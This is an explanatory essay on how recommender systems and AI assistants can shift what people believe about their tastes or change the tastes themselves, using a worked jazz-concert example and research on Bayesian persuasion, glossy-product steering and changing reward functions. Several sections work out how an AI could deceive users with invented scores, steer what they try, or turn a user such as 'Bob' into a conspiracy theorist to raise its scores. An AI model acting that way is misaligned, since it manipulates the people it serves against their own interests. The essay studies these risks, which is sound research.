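# Changing a person's beliefs about their preferences versus changing the preferences themselves

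## A model of a person who is unsure what they like

A person's preferences are how much they would like each of the options open to them. People often do not know what they like until they try it, so their beliefs about their preferences can differ from the preferences themselves. When someone starts choosing differently, they may have changed their mind about how much they would enjoy an option, or how much they would actually enjoy it may have changed. Recommender systems, which pick the films, songs and posts a person sees, and AI assistants that give advice can cause either change.

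Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, give an example of a change in someone's beliefs about their preferences. One of the three had always believed she disliked celeriac, but when she finally ate some, she liked it. In their account, her preference had been there all along, and experience corrected her estimate of it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a change in the preferences themselves. A recommender system optimizes for immediate enjoyment and so shows more and more short, fast videos, until its users may have lost some of their appetite for anything long. Those users could have been right at the start that they liked long films, and still have come to like them less.

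Standard rational-choice theory has trouble describing either a change in preferences or a change in beliefs about them. It holds a person's fundamental preferences fixed, so every change of mind about an option must come from new information. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, object with the example of a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes the rest of his life to charity. It seems unsatisfactory to them to explain this only by facts he learned from the crash. The theory also usually assumes that people know their own tastes. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, drops that assumption and models a person who has only a rough idea of their own utility function. A model of what an AI does to someone has to allow both that the person's tastes can change and that the person may not know what they are.

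### The parts of the model

Take a set of options, and write a for any one of them. The preference parameter, θ, is the quantity that fixes how much the person would in fact like each option; u(a; θ) stands for that amount. The person does not observe θ. What they have is a belief about it, a probability P(θ) for each value it might take. From the belief comes the expected liking of an option, which is how much the person thinks they will like it, averaged over the possibilities:

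expected liking of a = sum over all θ of P(θ) × u(a; θ)

Experienced liking is u(a; θ) at the true θ, which is how much the person likes option a once they have it. The person chooses the option with the highest expected liking.

A person is deciding, for example, between a jazz concert and a film. The film is certain to be worth 5 to them. The concert is worth either 2 or 8, and θ is that number. They give 8 a probability of 40%, so the concert's expected liking is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, and they choose the film. If q is the probability they give to 8, the concert's expected liking is 2 + 6q, which exceeds 5 when q is above one half.

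Economists have built larger versions of this model. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who does not know her true marginal utilities and buys according to her estimates of them. After consuming something, she feels a utility that depends on her true marginal utilities plus random noise, and she updates her estimates. The jazz example leaves out the noise, so one evening at the club would be enough to reveal the person's true taste for jazz. The paper keeps true tastes constant, but here θ may also change between choices, as it does in formal models of changing reward functions.

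The model assumes that at any given moment there is a θ that the person can be right or wrong about. Many psychologists would not accept this. Delaney and colleagues remark that psychological models often contain no stable underlying preference, and a person who makes up a liking on the spot when asked is not discovering it. But the model requires only that the person would enjoy tonight's concert to some definite degree, whatever they now expect, and not that their preferences stay the same for life.

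Beliefs move in response to evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. In words: multiply the probability of each possible value by how likely the evidence would be if that value were the true one, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. In symbols, for evidence e,

P(θ | e) = P(e | θ) × P(θ) / P(e)

where P(e) is the sum of P(e | θ) × P(θ) over all the values of θ. Suppose an AI assistant tells the person that they will love the concert, and the person thinks it would say so 70% of the time to someone who would love it and 20% of the time to someone who would not. The two products are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Their sum is 0.40, and 0.28 / 0.40 gives a new belief of 70%. Nothing in the arithmetic depends on the assistant being as reliable as the person supposes.

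The choice rule is a simplification that suits a single evening better than a series of them. Over two evenings, seeing a film each time is worth 10. A concert on the first evening has an expected liking of only 4.4, but it also reveals θ, so the person can go to another concert on the second evening if the first was an 8 and see a film otherwise. The second evening then has an expected liking of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2, which brings the total to 10.6. A person who plans ahead should therefore try the jazz. Cooke makes the same point with a commuter, Alice, who takes the bus when she expects never to face the choice again and tries an Uber once she learns that she will. An observer who ignores the value of finding out would wrongly conclude that her tastes had reversed.

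People follow the rule approximately. Delaney and colleagues had 646 online participants buy imaginary fruits worth points, which converted to money. Participants started with only noisy guesses of each fruit's value. Across all rounds, they chose the bundle they believed had the highest value 61% of the time, rising from near 42% in the first round to between 65% and 69% in the last. Some of the departures from the rule look like experimenting. Others look like error, since in 21% of all choices people took a fruit they had already tried over another they knew to be better. Because the experimenters assigned the values, the result is evidence about how people act on uncertain values, not how they sense their own tastes.

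### Three cases

At the start, the concert would in fact be worth 2 to the person, but they think there is a 40% chance it would be worth 8, and they see the film. Three things can then happen.

| | True θ | Belief in "8" | Expected liking of concert | Choice | Experienced liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 40% | 4.4 | film | 5 |
| (a) Belief shift only | 2 | 70% | 6.2 | concert | 2 |
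| (b) Preference shift, belief follows | 8 | 70% | 6.2 | concert | 8 |
| (c) Preference shift, belief stays | 8 | 40% | 4.4 | film | 5 |

In case (a), the assistant's remark has the effect calculated above. The person goes, and their evening is worth 3 less than the film they gave up. This is a belief shift because the remark changed the probabilities but not the preference parameter.

Case (b) is a preference shift. Say the assistant has been playing jazz in the person's kitchen for a month and the music has grown on them, so that θ is now 8. Bayes' rule alone does not cover this, because it updates beliefs about a fixed quantity. The person also needs a model of how their tastes change. If they think a month of listening has an even chance of turning a 2 into an 8 (and never does the reverse), their belief that θ is 8 rises from 40% to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, the same as in case (a). They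 go to the concert, as before, but this time they love it. Someone who saw only the tickets would see a film and then a concert in both cases.

Case (c) starts with the same month of music, but the person has not paid attention to it and still thinks they probably dislike jazz. The expected liking stays at 4.4, so they watch the film. Their taste has changed completely, but their behaviour doesn't show it. They lose 3 by staying away, and they don't find out because they never go. A similar problem appears in the fruit experiment, although the true values there never changed. Only half of the participants who had twenty rounds tried every fruit, and by the end their beliefs had fallen below the true values on average, because people tend to try things they overrate and correct the mistake, but leave alone things they underrate.

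In this model, the preference parameter θ affects choice only through the person's beliefs about it, P(θ). Changing θ changes what the person will feel at the concert, but it changes whether they go only if it also affects P(θ).

In the more usual model, people know their tastes, so θ affects choice directly. Case (a) cannot arise because the person has no uncertainty for the assistant to work on, and case (c) cannot arise because a person whose θ rises to 8 buys a ticket at the next opportunity. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes this model's assumption, that behaviour is "noisily-optimal" with respect to preferences that stay the same, as central to the methods by which machines learn preferences. The noise is usually modelled by making the probability of choosing an option proportional to e raised to the power of the option's value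 times a constant (here 1).

Suppose a thousand people are in the starting position, with a true θ of 2 and a belief of 40%, and they choose with this sort of noise. If they knew their taste, about 47 of them would go to the concert. But they act on an expected liking of 4.4, so about 354 go. An AI that assumes they know what they like will infer from the 354 that the concert is worth 4.4 to them, a value that θ cannot take. If an advertisement then raises everyone's belief to 70%, about 769 go, and the same AI will record that their taste for jazz has risen to 6.2, even though only their beliefs have changed.

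The fix is to replace the person's actual taste in the model with their estimate of it. One of the models in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) does this. In that model, the person chooses noisily according to a current estimate of their own reward function (the function that scores outcomes and represents what a person wants), and the estimate approaches the truth over time. The true reward function stays fixed, so the model can represent case (a) but not (b) or (c).

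### Beliefs about oneself and beliefs about the world

The person deciding about the concert may also be unsure who is playing tonight, and this belief about the world also affects expected liking. Suppose that a person with a θ of 8 would have a liking of 8 for the advertised quartet but only 2 for any replacement. If the person is 70% sure that their θ is 8, and the quartet is certain to play, the concert's expected liking is 6.2. If the pianist is ill and the quartet has an even chance of cancelling, the chance of a liking of 8 falls to 35%. Expected liking then falls to 4.1 and the person chooses the film, even though neither their taste nor their belief about their taste has changed.

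Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour have mostly studied beliefs about the world. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) consider someone who takes a long route and ends up at a vegetarian café on a day when the noodle shop is closed. They may have wanted the café, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. An algorithm that assumes everyone has full knowledge will miss the second possibility. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) have a person judge the moves of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The person approves of a move to the left because they wrongly think that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right. An AI that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes the person knows this too, will infer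 that they value something at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this error by fitting the reward along the path separately from the person's own estimate of what will come after it.

Neither method covers the jazz example, because in both methods the person knows their own reward function and is mistaken only about their surroundings. Beliefs about oneself are also harder to check. A person can find out from the club's website whether the quartet is playing, but can't look up whether θ is 2 or 8. Decision theorists traditionally measure a person's probabilities by offering bets on events, but Cooke notes that nobody can settle a bet on an event that only the bettor can observe.

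Terminology can hide the difference. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) also use θ in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, but they use it for a person's whole cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. They define it this broadly because existing reward-learning techniques mix all of these together. Even so, they think it strange to say that the reward function has changed when only a belief about the world has changed.

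### Why an AI that learns from behaviour needs the distinction

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that many AI systems infer human preferences more or less directly from human choices. This is harmless for some purposes, but it becomes a problem when the system acts on what it has inferred. A venue forecasting how many seats it will fill tonight, for example, needs only people's expected liking, and its forecast is the same whether or not an expected liking of 6.2 rests on a sound belief.

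Chan and colleagues proved a result about a choice much like the one between the film and the concert. A person chooses repeatedly between an option of known value and one of unknown value, always asking for whichever has been better so far. A robot carries out the request it has heard most often, which would be sensible if the person knew what they liked. In some of these problems, the person and the robot can settle on the known option forever even though the other is better. If evenings vary in quality, one bad night at the club could be enough for the person to stop asking for jazz, and for the robot to mistake this for a settled taste and stop arranging it. A robot that allows for the person's learning does better by first exposing them to the unfamiliar option, then watching what they ask for.

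The distinction also affects how to score an AI's success. Cases (a) and (b) get the same score if it is based on whether the person goes to the concert, or on how much they expect to like it. For beliefs, Carroll and colleagues suggest one possible remedy, which is to judge outcomes as the person would if their beliefs were correct. This gives 2 instead of 6.2 in case (a). They doubt that anyone can fully separate preferences from everything else that shapes a person's judgments.

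Part of the difficulty is that most of the data an AI has to learn from is observational, meaning records of people's choices gathered without a controlled intervention. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines a quantity as identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the model's assumptions, would determine its value uniquely. In the jazz example, a record of a film last month and a concert tonight does not identify θ, since it fits a value of 2 as well as a value of 8. A truthful report from the person on the way home would identify it.

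## How an AI can shift a person's estimate of a fixed preference

An AI can shift what a person believes about their taste for jazz by giving them evidence, honest or not, or by choosing what they get to try. How far it can shift that belief depends largely on whether the person understands where the evidence comes from.

### Honest evidence

Suppose an app plays people a few recordings, measures how they react and tells them whether jazz suits them. It is right 80% of the time, for both people who would love the concert and people who wouldn't, and its users know this. Consider a user who thinks there is a 40% chance that their θ is 8. After a positive result, the two products in Bayes' rule are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so their belief rises to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%. After a negative result, the products are 0.08 and 0.48, so their belief falls to about 14%.

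The chance of a positive result is 44%, so the average belief after the test is 0.44 × 0.727 + 0.56 × 0.143 = 0.40, the same as before the test. This is true of any honest test. Someone who could foresee that a test would raise their belief on average ought to have raised it already. For each possible result e, the new belief is P(e | 8) × P(8) / P(e). Averaging multiplies each new belief by P(e), which cancels the denominator, and the remaining terms sum to P(8). The belief is therefore a martingale (its expected next value is its present value), a property that economists can check against records of what people believed over time.

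The average stays steady because two opposite changes cancel out. Suppose the 40% is accurate, so that out of a thousand such people, 400 have a θ of 8 and 600 have a θ of 2. On average, the test raises the estimate to 61% for the 400 and lowers it to 26% for the 600.

This constraint doesn't apply to choices, because people change what they do only when their belief crosses 50%. Without the test, nobody goes to the concert. With it, 440 people go, and 320 of them love it. With a perfect test, only the 400 people who would love it would go. A venue that wants to sell more tickets therefore does better with the less accurate test.

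### Truthful evidence designed to persuade

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a designer can gain in this way. In its main example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to be right. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if the evidence raises that chance to at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but has to report all the results. A complete investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The best investigation for the prosecutor leads to a conviction 60% of the time, even though the judge knows the prosecutor designed it to get convictions.

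The same reasoning limits the share of people, g, who go to the concert. Everyone who goes must have a belief of at least 0.5, and everyone else's belief is at least 0, so the average belief is at least 0.5 × g. Honest evidence keeps the average at 0.4, so g can be at most 0.8.

To reach that limit, everyone who stays at home must be certain that they wouldn't like the concert, and everyone who goes must believe there is exactly a 50% chance that they would (and go when indifferent). A test does this if it gives a positive result to all 400 people with a θ of 8 and to two thirds of the 600 with a θ of 2. Of the 800 people who get a positive result, half will like the concert. The app might manage this by playing only the most tuneful recordings, which all future fans and most other people enjoy. The test works even if the app publishes how it works. For any starting belief q below one half,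 the largest share of people the app can send to the concert is 2q.

The designer gains because nobody was going anyway, so giving all the bad news to 200 people loses no ticket sales. Doing so makes the designer's message to the other 800 just credible enough to persuade them to go.

Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the theory to people who are unsure of their own tastes. A car dealer offering test drives, or a software company offering a free trial, decides how much a customer learns about whether the product suits them. The best trial for the seller leaves some customers sure that the product isn't for them and others only just willing to buy. The buyers gain nothing on average. Likewise, of the 800 people at the concert, half are better off by 3 than they would have been at the film, and half are worse off by 3.

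The result depends on two assumptions that an AI may not meet. The first is that people learn nothing more before they decide. The 800 are exactly at the threshold, so a slightly discouraging word from a friend would keep any of them at home. To allow for this, the designer would have to leave a margin and accept that fewer people will come. The second is that the designer fixes the test in advance and can't distort its result. A customer on a test drive sees the result directly, but the user of an app can't see how it arrived at a match score. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that if people are rational, a designer who can't commit to a test in this way never gains more than one who can. So 80% is a ceiling for anyone trying to persuade people who understand how the evidence came about, whether or not such persuasion counts as manipulation.

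### False or misread evidence

Kamenica (2019), in a review of the research that followed, restricts the theory to decision makers who understand how the information they receive is generated. If the app instead gives everyone a positive result while its users still think it is right 80% of the time, all thousand raise their estimates to 73% and go.

The average belief has risen from 40% to 73%, which honest evidence could not do. In the averaging above, P(e) cancelled because the results turned up as often as the person expected. Here the person expected a positive result 44% of the time, but the app produces one 100% of the time, so P(e) no longer cancels. If people take a second invented score to be independent of the first, their belief rises to 91%, and a third such score raises it to 98%.

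| Evidence given to 1,000 people | Go to the concert | Like it at 8 | Like it at 2 | Average gain over the film, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest test, right 80% of the time | 440 | 320 | 120 | +0.6 |
| Perfect test | 400 | 400 | 0 | +1.2 |
| Truthful test designed to fill seats | 800 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Invented positive score | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | −0.6 |

Only the invented score leaves people worse off on average than if they had heard nothing. People who understand their evidence can always ignore it and see the film, so the evidence can't harm them on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that an audience systematically harmed by persuasion is probably not fully rational.

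Suspicion limits how far an invented score can shift a person's belief. Suppose the person thinks there is an even chance that the app gives everyone a positive result. A positive result then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 90% if θ is 8, and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 60% if θ is 2. The two products in Bayes' rule, 0.4 × 0.9 and 0.6 × 0.6, are both 0.36, so the person's belief that θ is 8 rises to exactly 50%. Anyone more suspicious stays at home. But this limit depends on what the person believes about the app, so an app that has been honest for years can shift the belief further by lying.

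True evidence can have the same effect. "People like you love this" may be true of the people who went, but most of them bought tickets because they already expected to enjoy the music, so they are a poor guide to someone who has never wanted to go. A person who takes them for a random sample of similar people will overestimate how likely they are to enjoy it, just as with the invented score. Psychologists rely on a similar misunderstanding when they give people false feedback about their own choices.

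### Steering what people try

A platform can also mislead people about their tastes through their own experience. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) model a platform that offers a user one product at a time, at a price it chooses. Each product is permanently good or bad. Quality can differ between users, so it can represent how well a product fits a user's taste. The user learns about a product's quality by using it. A good product never produces bad news. A bad one eventually does, but if it is "glossy", an attractive feature hides its faults for a while. One of their examples is a mobile game with fine graphics and easy early wins. A jazz club with a beautiful room and free drinks for newcomers might have the same effect.

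The user knows that some bad products are glossy, but not which. As long as no bad news comes, the user grows more confident that the product is good, and the platform charges a price equal to the probability the user currently assigns to that. In the paper's "pre-AI environment", the platform knows no more than the user and, until bad news arrives, offers whichever product the user thinks is most likely to be good. In the post-AI environment, the platform has learned from similar customers which products start out glossy for this user. The user doesn't realise this, so they draw no conclusions from what the platform offers.

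A small calculation shows why the platform may then prefer a bad product. Suppose the user gives each of two concert series a 40% chance of being a good fit and thinks half of all bad fits are glossy, which leaves a 30% chance of a glossy bad fit and a 30% chance of a plain one. The user eventually notices a plain bad fit, so after a long run of pleasant evenings, their estimate that a series is a good fit approaches 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%. The platform knows that the first series is glossy and the second is not. If the gloss never wears off, the user will never discover that the first is a bad fit and will pay more and more for it. The second has a 43% chance of being a plain bad fit, in which case the user will find out and stop paying, so the platform earns more by offering the first, which it knows to be bad.

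If the gloss wears off within days, the incentive reverses and the platform steers the user towards the better product, because the glossy series is certain to disappoint soon while the other will probably turn out well. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's extra information raises its profits in both situations, but makes users better off when gloss is short-lived and worse off when it lasts. They also prove that when gloss lasts, adding products can harm users further, because a larger catalogue is more likely to contain something glossy. This result requires that there are already enough products and that the user has similar expectations of all of them.

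The platform in this model never makes a false statement, and every pleasant evening really happens. The user's mistake is to treat the evenings as if the platform had picked them without any special knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the platform could not use what it knows if users were suspicious enough to take any departure from the product they most favour as a sign of manipulation. Whether users gain or lose depends on how long gloss lasts on actual platforms, which the theorems don't establish.

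### Helping someone find out what they like

In the assistive multi-armed bandit of Chan and colleagues, a robot uses the same power for the person's benefit. A multi-armed bandit is a problem of repeated choice between options whose payoffs vary around unknown averages, like a row of slot machines. In each round of the assistive version, the person asks for an option, the robot carries out that option or a different one, and the person experiences the result. For example, the robot can stop arranging jazz after one bad night. It observes the person's requests but never how much they enjoyed the results. It tries to minimize regret, which is the total shortfall compared with choosing the best option every time.

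If the person already knows their tastes and only occasionally asks for the wrong thing, a robot that carries out the most frequent request keeps its expected regret below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can bring the average regret per round down to zero for someone who is still learning, provided that person asks most often for whatever has been best so far. The robot follows the most frequent request except in increasingly rare rounds when it tries each option in turn. Because these trials never stop completely, the person's impression of every option eventually becomes accurate, and so do their requests. In the jazz example, the robot would occasionally book the concert for someone who had asked for the film.

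Someone who chooses well alone is not always easy to help. A person who stays with an option after a good result and switches at random after a bad one never settles on the best option alone. With the robot's help, they can do as well as the best possible learner, because the robot can infer from each request exactly how the last round went. Chan and colleagues give a lower bound on how much information the requests must carry about which option is best. With four options and at most a 10% chance of error, the bound is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits.

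Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated people, who chose among four options in each of 50 rounds and received a reward of 1 or 0 each time. They trained one robot for each type of learner, and another on the assumption that the person knows what they like but sometimes chooses wrongly. The table shows the change in total reward compared with having no robot.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot trained for this type | Robot that assumes the person knows their tastes |
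|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stay after a good result, switch after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Best option so far, with a bonus for uncertain ones and some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the mathematical optimum | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no robot for four of the five types. But the gains in the middle column depend on knowing how the person learns, and a robot trained for the wrong type of learner often did harm too. The exception was the robot trained for the first type, which helped all four types that had room to improve. None of these learners was a real person, which Chan and colleagues list among the main limitations.

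*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), a short follow-up, simulated people who avoid risk too much. The robot helping them had information about this bias and corrected for it. When the riskier option was better, the robot raised the average return from 82.0 to 84.1, a difference just short of statistical significance, while an unbiased learner got 100.4. When the safer option was better, the correction lowered the return from 161.4 to 159.2.

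Much of the newer theory again assumes that people know what they want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that shares a person's reward function without knowing what that function is. The person's preferences can change from round to round, but the person always observes them, and their sequence is fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't influence it. The person also knows the objective in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a person who is still learning, but their AI only watches, and they leave open what it could gain by acting.

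*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) studies the problem in shopping assistants built on language models. Someone buying their first hiking boots can't say how deep the tread should be if they have never heard of tread depth. In the paper's model, shoppers can state some preferences, such as a price limit, when asked. They can state others only after seeing examples, and others only after an explanation. The paper calls this constructing preferences, but in its formal model each user has a fixed target item from the start, and the conversation only adds to the features on which they have an opinion. The model therefore describes learning about a fixed preference.

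Researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. This shows that the help produced answers, but not that the answers were correct or reflected a settled taste.

Saracay and colleagues then tested five language models on simulated shoppers. After up to five turns of conversation, the model recommended five items and the shopper picked one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, shoppers picked the right item 94.3% of the time when the model had their full preferences in advance, and 27.6% when it had to help them work out their preferences. No model got above 56% on this second task in any of the three product categories. Newer models have appeared since, but the gap shows that searching was not the main difficulty.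 The models often asked questions that the shopper couldn't yet answer, or left out of their reports the information the shopper needed to recognise the right item.

### When a false belief corrects itself

If one evening of jazz reveals θ, someone who falsely believes jazz is wonderful loses 3 only once. Someone with a θ of 8 who falsely believes jazz is dreary loses the same amount every evening, because they never go and so never correct the belief. Participants in Delaney and colleagues' experiment similarly went on underrating fruits they hadn't tried.

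When evenings vary, some people who would like jazz give up on it too soon. Suppose someone with a θ of 8 has a good night four times in five, and someone with a θ of 2 has one once in five. A good night then multiplies the odds that θ is 8 by four, and a bad night divides them by four. If the invented score has raised all thousand people's estimates of the chance that their θ is 8 to 73%, and they decide one evening at a time, they stop going once they have had one more bad night than good, because their estimate is then back to 40%. All 600 people with a θ of 2 eventually stop, after an average of 1 / (0.8 − 0.2), or about 1.7, evenings. Someone with a θ of 8 has a 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%, chance of ever stopping. So 100 of the 400 people who would have liked jazz give it up for good after an unlucky start, while the other 300 keep going because of the invented score.

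A person who plans ahead will sometimes test a low opinion, but not if it is too low. In the simpler case where one evening reveals θ, trying the concert loses an expected 3 − 6q on the first evening, where q is the probability the person gives to θ being 8, and gains an expected 3q on every later evening. At 40%, one later evening is enough to make the concert worth trying, as in the earlier two-evening example. If an app falsely tells the person that jazz doesn't suit them, and they trust it to be right 80% of the time, q falls to 14% and they need more than five later evenings. A second false result lowers q to 4%, and they need more than 23. A streaming service that wants to keep someone at home with a film could therefore do it with a few discouraging scores, which the person would be unlikely to check.

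Trying an option doesn't always correct the mistake either. A person who tries one of Acemoglu and colleagues' glossy products keeps returning to it and enjoying it, and their belief moves further from the truth for as long as the gloss lasts.

An AI that learns from a person's choices can prolong an error in their estimate of a preference without any intention to mislead. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, model a user who doesn't know their own fixed preference parameter and can judge an item only as well as their experience of similar items allows. If the early recommendations lean towards films, the user learns a lot about films and little about concerts. When the system later suggests the right concert, the user may turn it down because of a poor estimate, and so lose the chance to improve that estimate. The refusal also leads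 the system to suggest fewer concerts. Yao and colleagues design a recommender that allows for this and prove that it can still find what the user likes best, though it takes longer when the user learns more slowly. The guarantee fails if the user's estimates never settle on the truth.

Watching for longer doesn't by itself solve the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can work out the best option for a learner whose average regret shrinks to zero by assuming that the latest choice is the best one. Someone who wrongly gave up on jazz years ago doesn't meet that condition, because they lose 3 every evening. The observer will see them consistently choose films and conclude that they prefer films.

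## How an AI can shift the preference itself

The scores, tests and trials in the last section changed what people believed about their taste for jazz, but not the taste itself. An assistant that plays jazz for someone every evening may change the taste. A model of this has to treat the person's preferences as something the AI's actions can change.

### A decision process with changing rewards

Researchers usually use a Markov decision process to model an AI that acts in steps. At each step, the world is in some state and the AI takes an action. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function scores the step. The AI looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function stays the same throughout.

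Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has five parts:

- a set S of states of the world
- a set Θ of reward parameters, where each value θ is a condition the person might be in
- a set A of actions
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after action a
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ, which is how a person in condition θ would score that step

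The transition function covers the world and the person jointly, so one action can change both. Each step has a possible score for each value of θ, and the process does not specify which of these scores the AI should add up.

People's preferences also change without any AI, so Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction baseline. They assume a policy, π_noop, that does nothing at every step, and ask how θ would develop under it. A policy π influences the person if

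Pr(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ Pr(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

where H is the horizon. Suppose the person's flatmate is about to play jazz all month, which would certainly bring them round to it. An assistant that plays jazz as well has no influence in this sense, because the person would have come to like it anyway. An assistant that talks the flatmate out of it does have influence, although the person's taste never moves.

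The baseline is hard to define for a recommender system because it has to show people something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat recommending ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is his natural self. He scores the AI's actions as follows.

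| Bob's condition when the AI acts | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time, which is roughly what a recommender system does when it learns from clicks. Bob starts as his natural self, so he gives the first conspiracy theory a score of −100. He gives each later one 100. Over H steps, the total is 10H if the AI does nothing and 100H − 200 if it influences Bob every time.

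| Steps | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of three steps or more, the AI does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and mixing the two actions does worse. Three steps of influence are worth −300 by Bob's original standards, but the AI applies those standards only to the first step.

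Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible conditions who can't return from the second to the first. If the average score per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be before it, an AI that maximizes moment-by-moment scores over a long enough horizon will bring the change about. In the jazz example, suppose a month of unwanted jazz in the kitchen lowers the person's score by 4, and afterwards they enjoy a concert worth 8 every month instead of a film worth 5. By the second concert they have gained 6 points, more than the 4 they lost. These scores don't settle whether an AI should do this, and the same numbers as Bob's also fit a personal trainer who nudges a tired client to exercise.

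A shorter horizon would protect Bob but not everyone. An AI that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it scores high at once and people only later come to distrust the recommendations. Scoring every step by the preferences the person had at the start would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he started as one. This method can even drive a person away from the preferences it serves. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him into a life that he then dislikes. It changes his preferences as a side effect, which still counts as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition.

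### Why the definition also covers beliefs

Bob may have come to believe the theories, which is a change in his beliefs about the world. He may have discovered that he had always liked such stories, or he may have come to like them. The numbers are the same in each case, because Carroll and colleagues' θ covers beliefs as well as preferences.

Under this definition, all three cases from the first section count as influence: (a) the assistant's remark, (b) the month of music and (c) the month of music that went unnoticed. Telling the person truthfully that the pianist is ill would count too.

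Carroll and colleagues would generally prefer not to count changes in belief or satiation (such as not wanting breakfast just after eating it) as changes in a person's reward function. But current methods for learning rewards can't reliably separate such factors from preferences. A method that assumes people choose almost optimally with full information may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone who clicks on a misleading headline likes being misled. Carroll and colleagues therefore informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would learn from them at that moment.

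The informal definition gives odd results in the jazz example. In case (a), the AI from the first section that assumes people know their tastes would value the concert at 4.4 before the assistant's remark and 6.2 after it, so by this definition the person's reward function has changed. In case (c), the same AI infers 4.4 both times, so the reward function counts as unchanged, even though this is the case where only the taste changed.

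Carroll and colleagues doubt that better methods will close this gap. One approach would be to correct for people's errors, but they cite earlier work showing that, in general, nobody can learn a person's biases from behaviour. The other would be to ask people when they can judge perfectly, but that might require them to know everything. These doubts apply more to values and life plans than to a taste for jazz, because in the simple version of the example, one evening at the club would reveal that taste.

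### Separate variables for taste and belief

The natural fix is to use separate variables for a person's taste and their beliefs about it. *Constructive Alignment* partly does this. Its model includes the state of the world and the person's preferences and beliefs, all of which can change at every step. But the beliefs are about the world, so the model can't represent someone who is wrong about their own taste.

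To cover the jazz example, let θ again be the preference parameter alone, and let P be the person's belief about it. The transition function becomes

T(s′, θ′, P′ | s, θ, P, a)

with any beliefs about the world in a further variable. Influence then divides into two kinds. These definitions extend the one that Carroll and colleagues give and do not appear in their paper.

- **Preference influence:** the probabilities of the possible sequences of θ differ between the AI's policy and the inaction baseline.
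- **Belief-only influence:** those probabilities are the same, but the probabilities of the possible joint sequences of θ and P differ.

The second definition has to cover tastes and beliefs together. Suppose one person loves jazz, another hates it, and both know their own tastes. If an AI convinced each of them that they had the opposite taste, there would still be one person who expects to love jazz and one who expects to hate it, and only the match between their beliefs and their tastes would have changed.

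| | θ without the AI | θ with the AI | Belief in "8" without the AI | Belief in "8" with the AI | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Remark | 2 | 2 | 40% | 70% | belief-only |
| (b) Month of music | 2 | 8 | 40% | 70% | preference, and belief follows |
| (c) Month of unnoticed music | 2 | 8 | 40% | 40% | preference |

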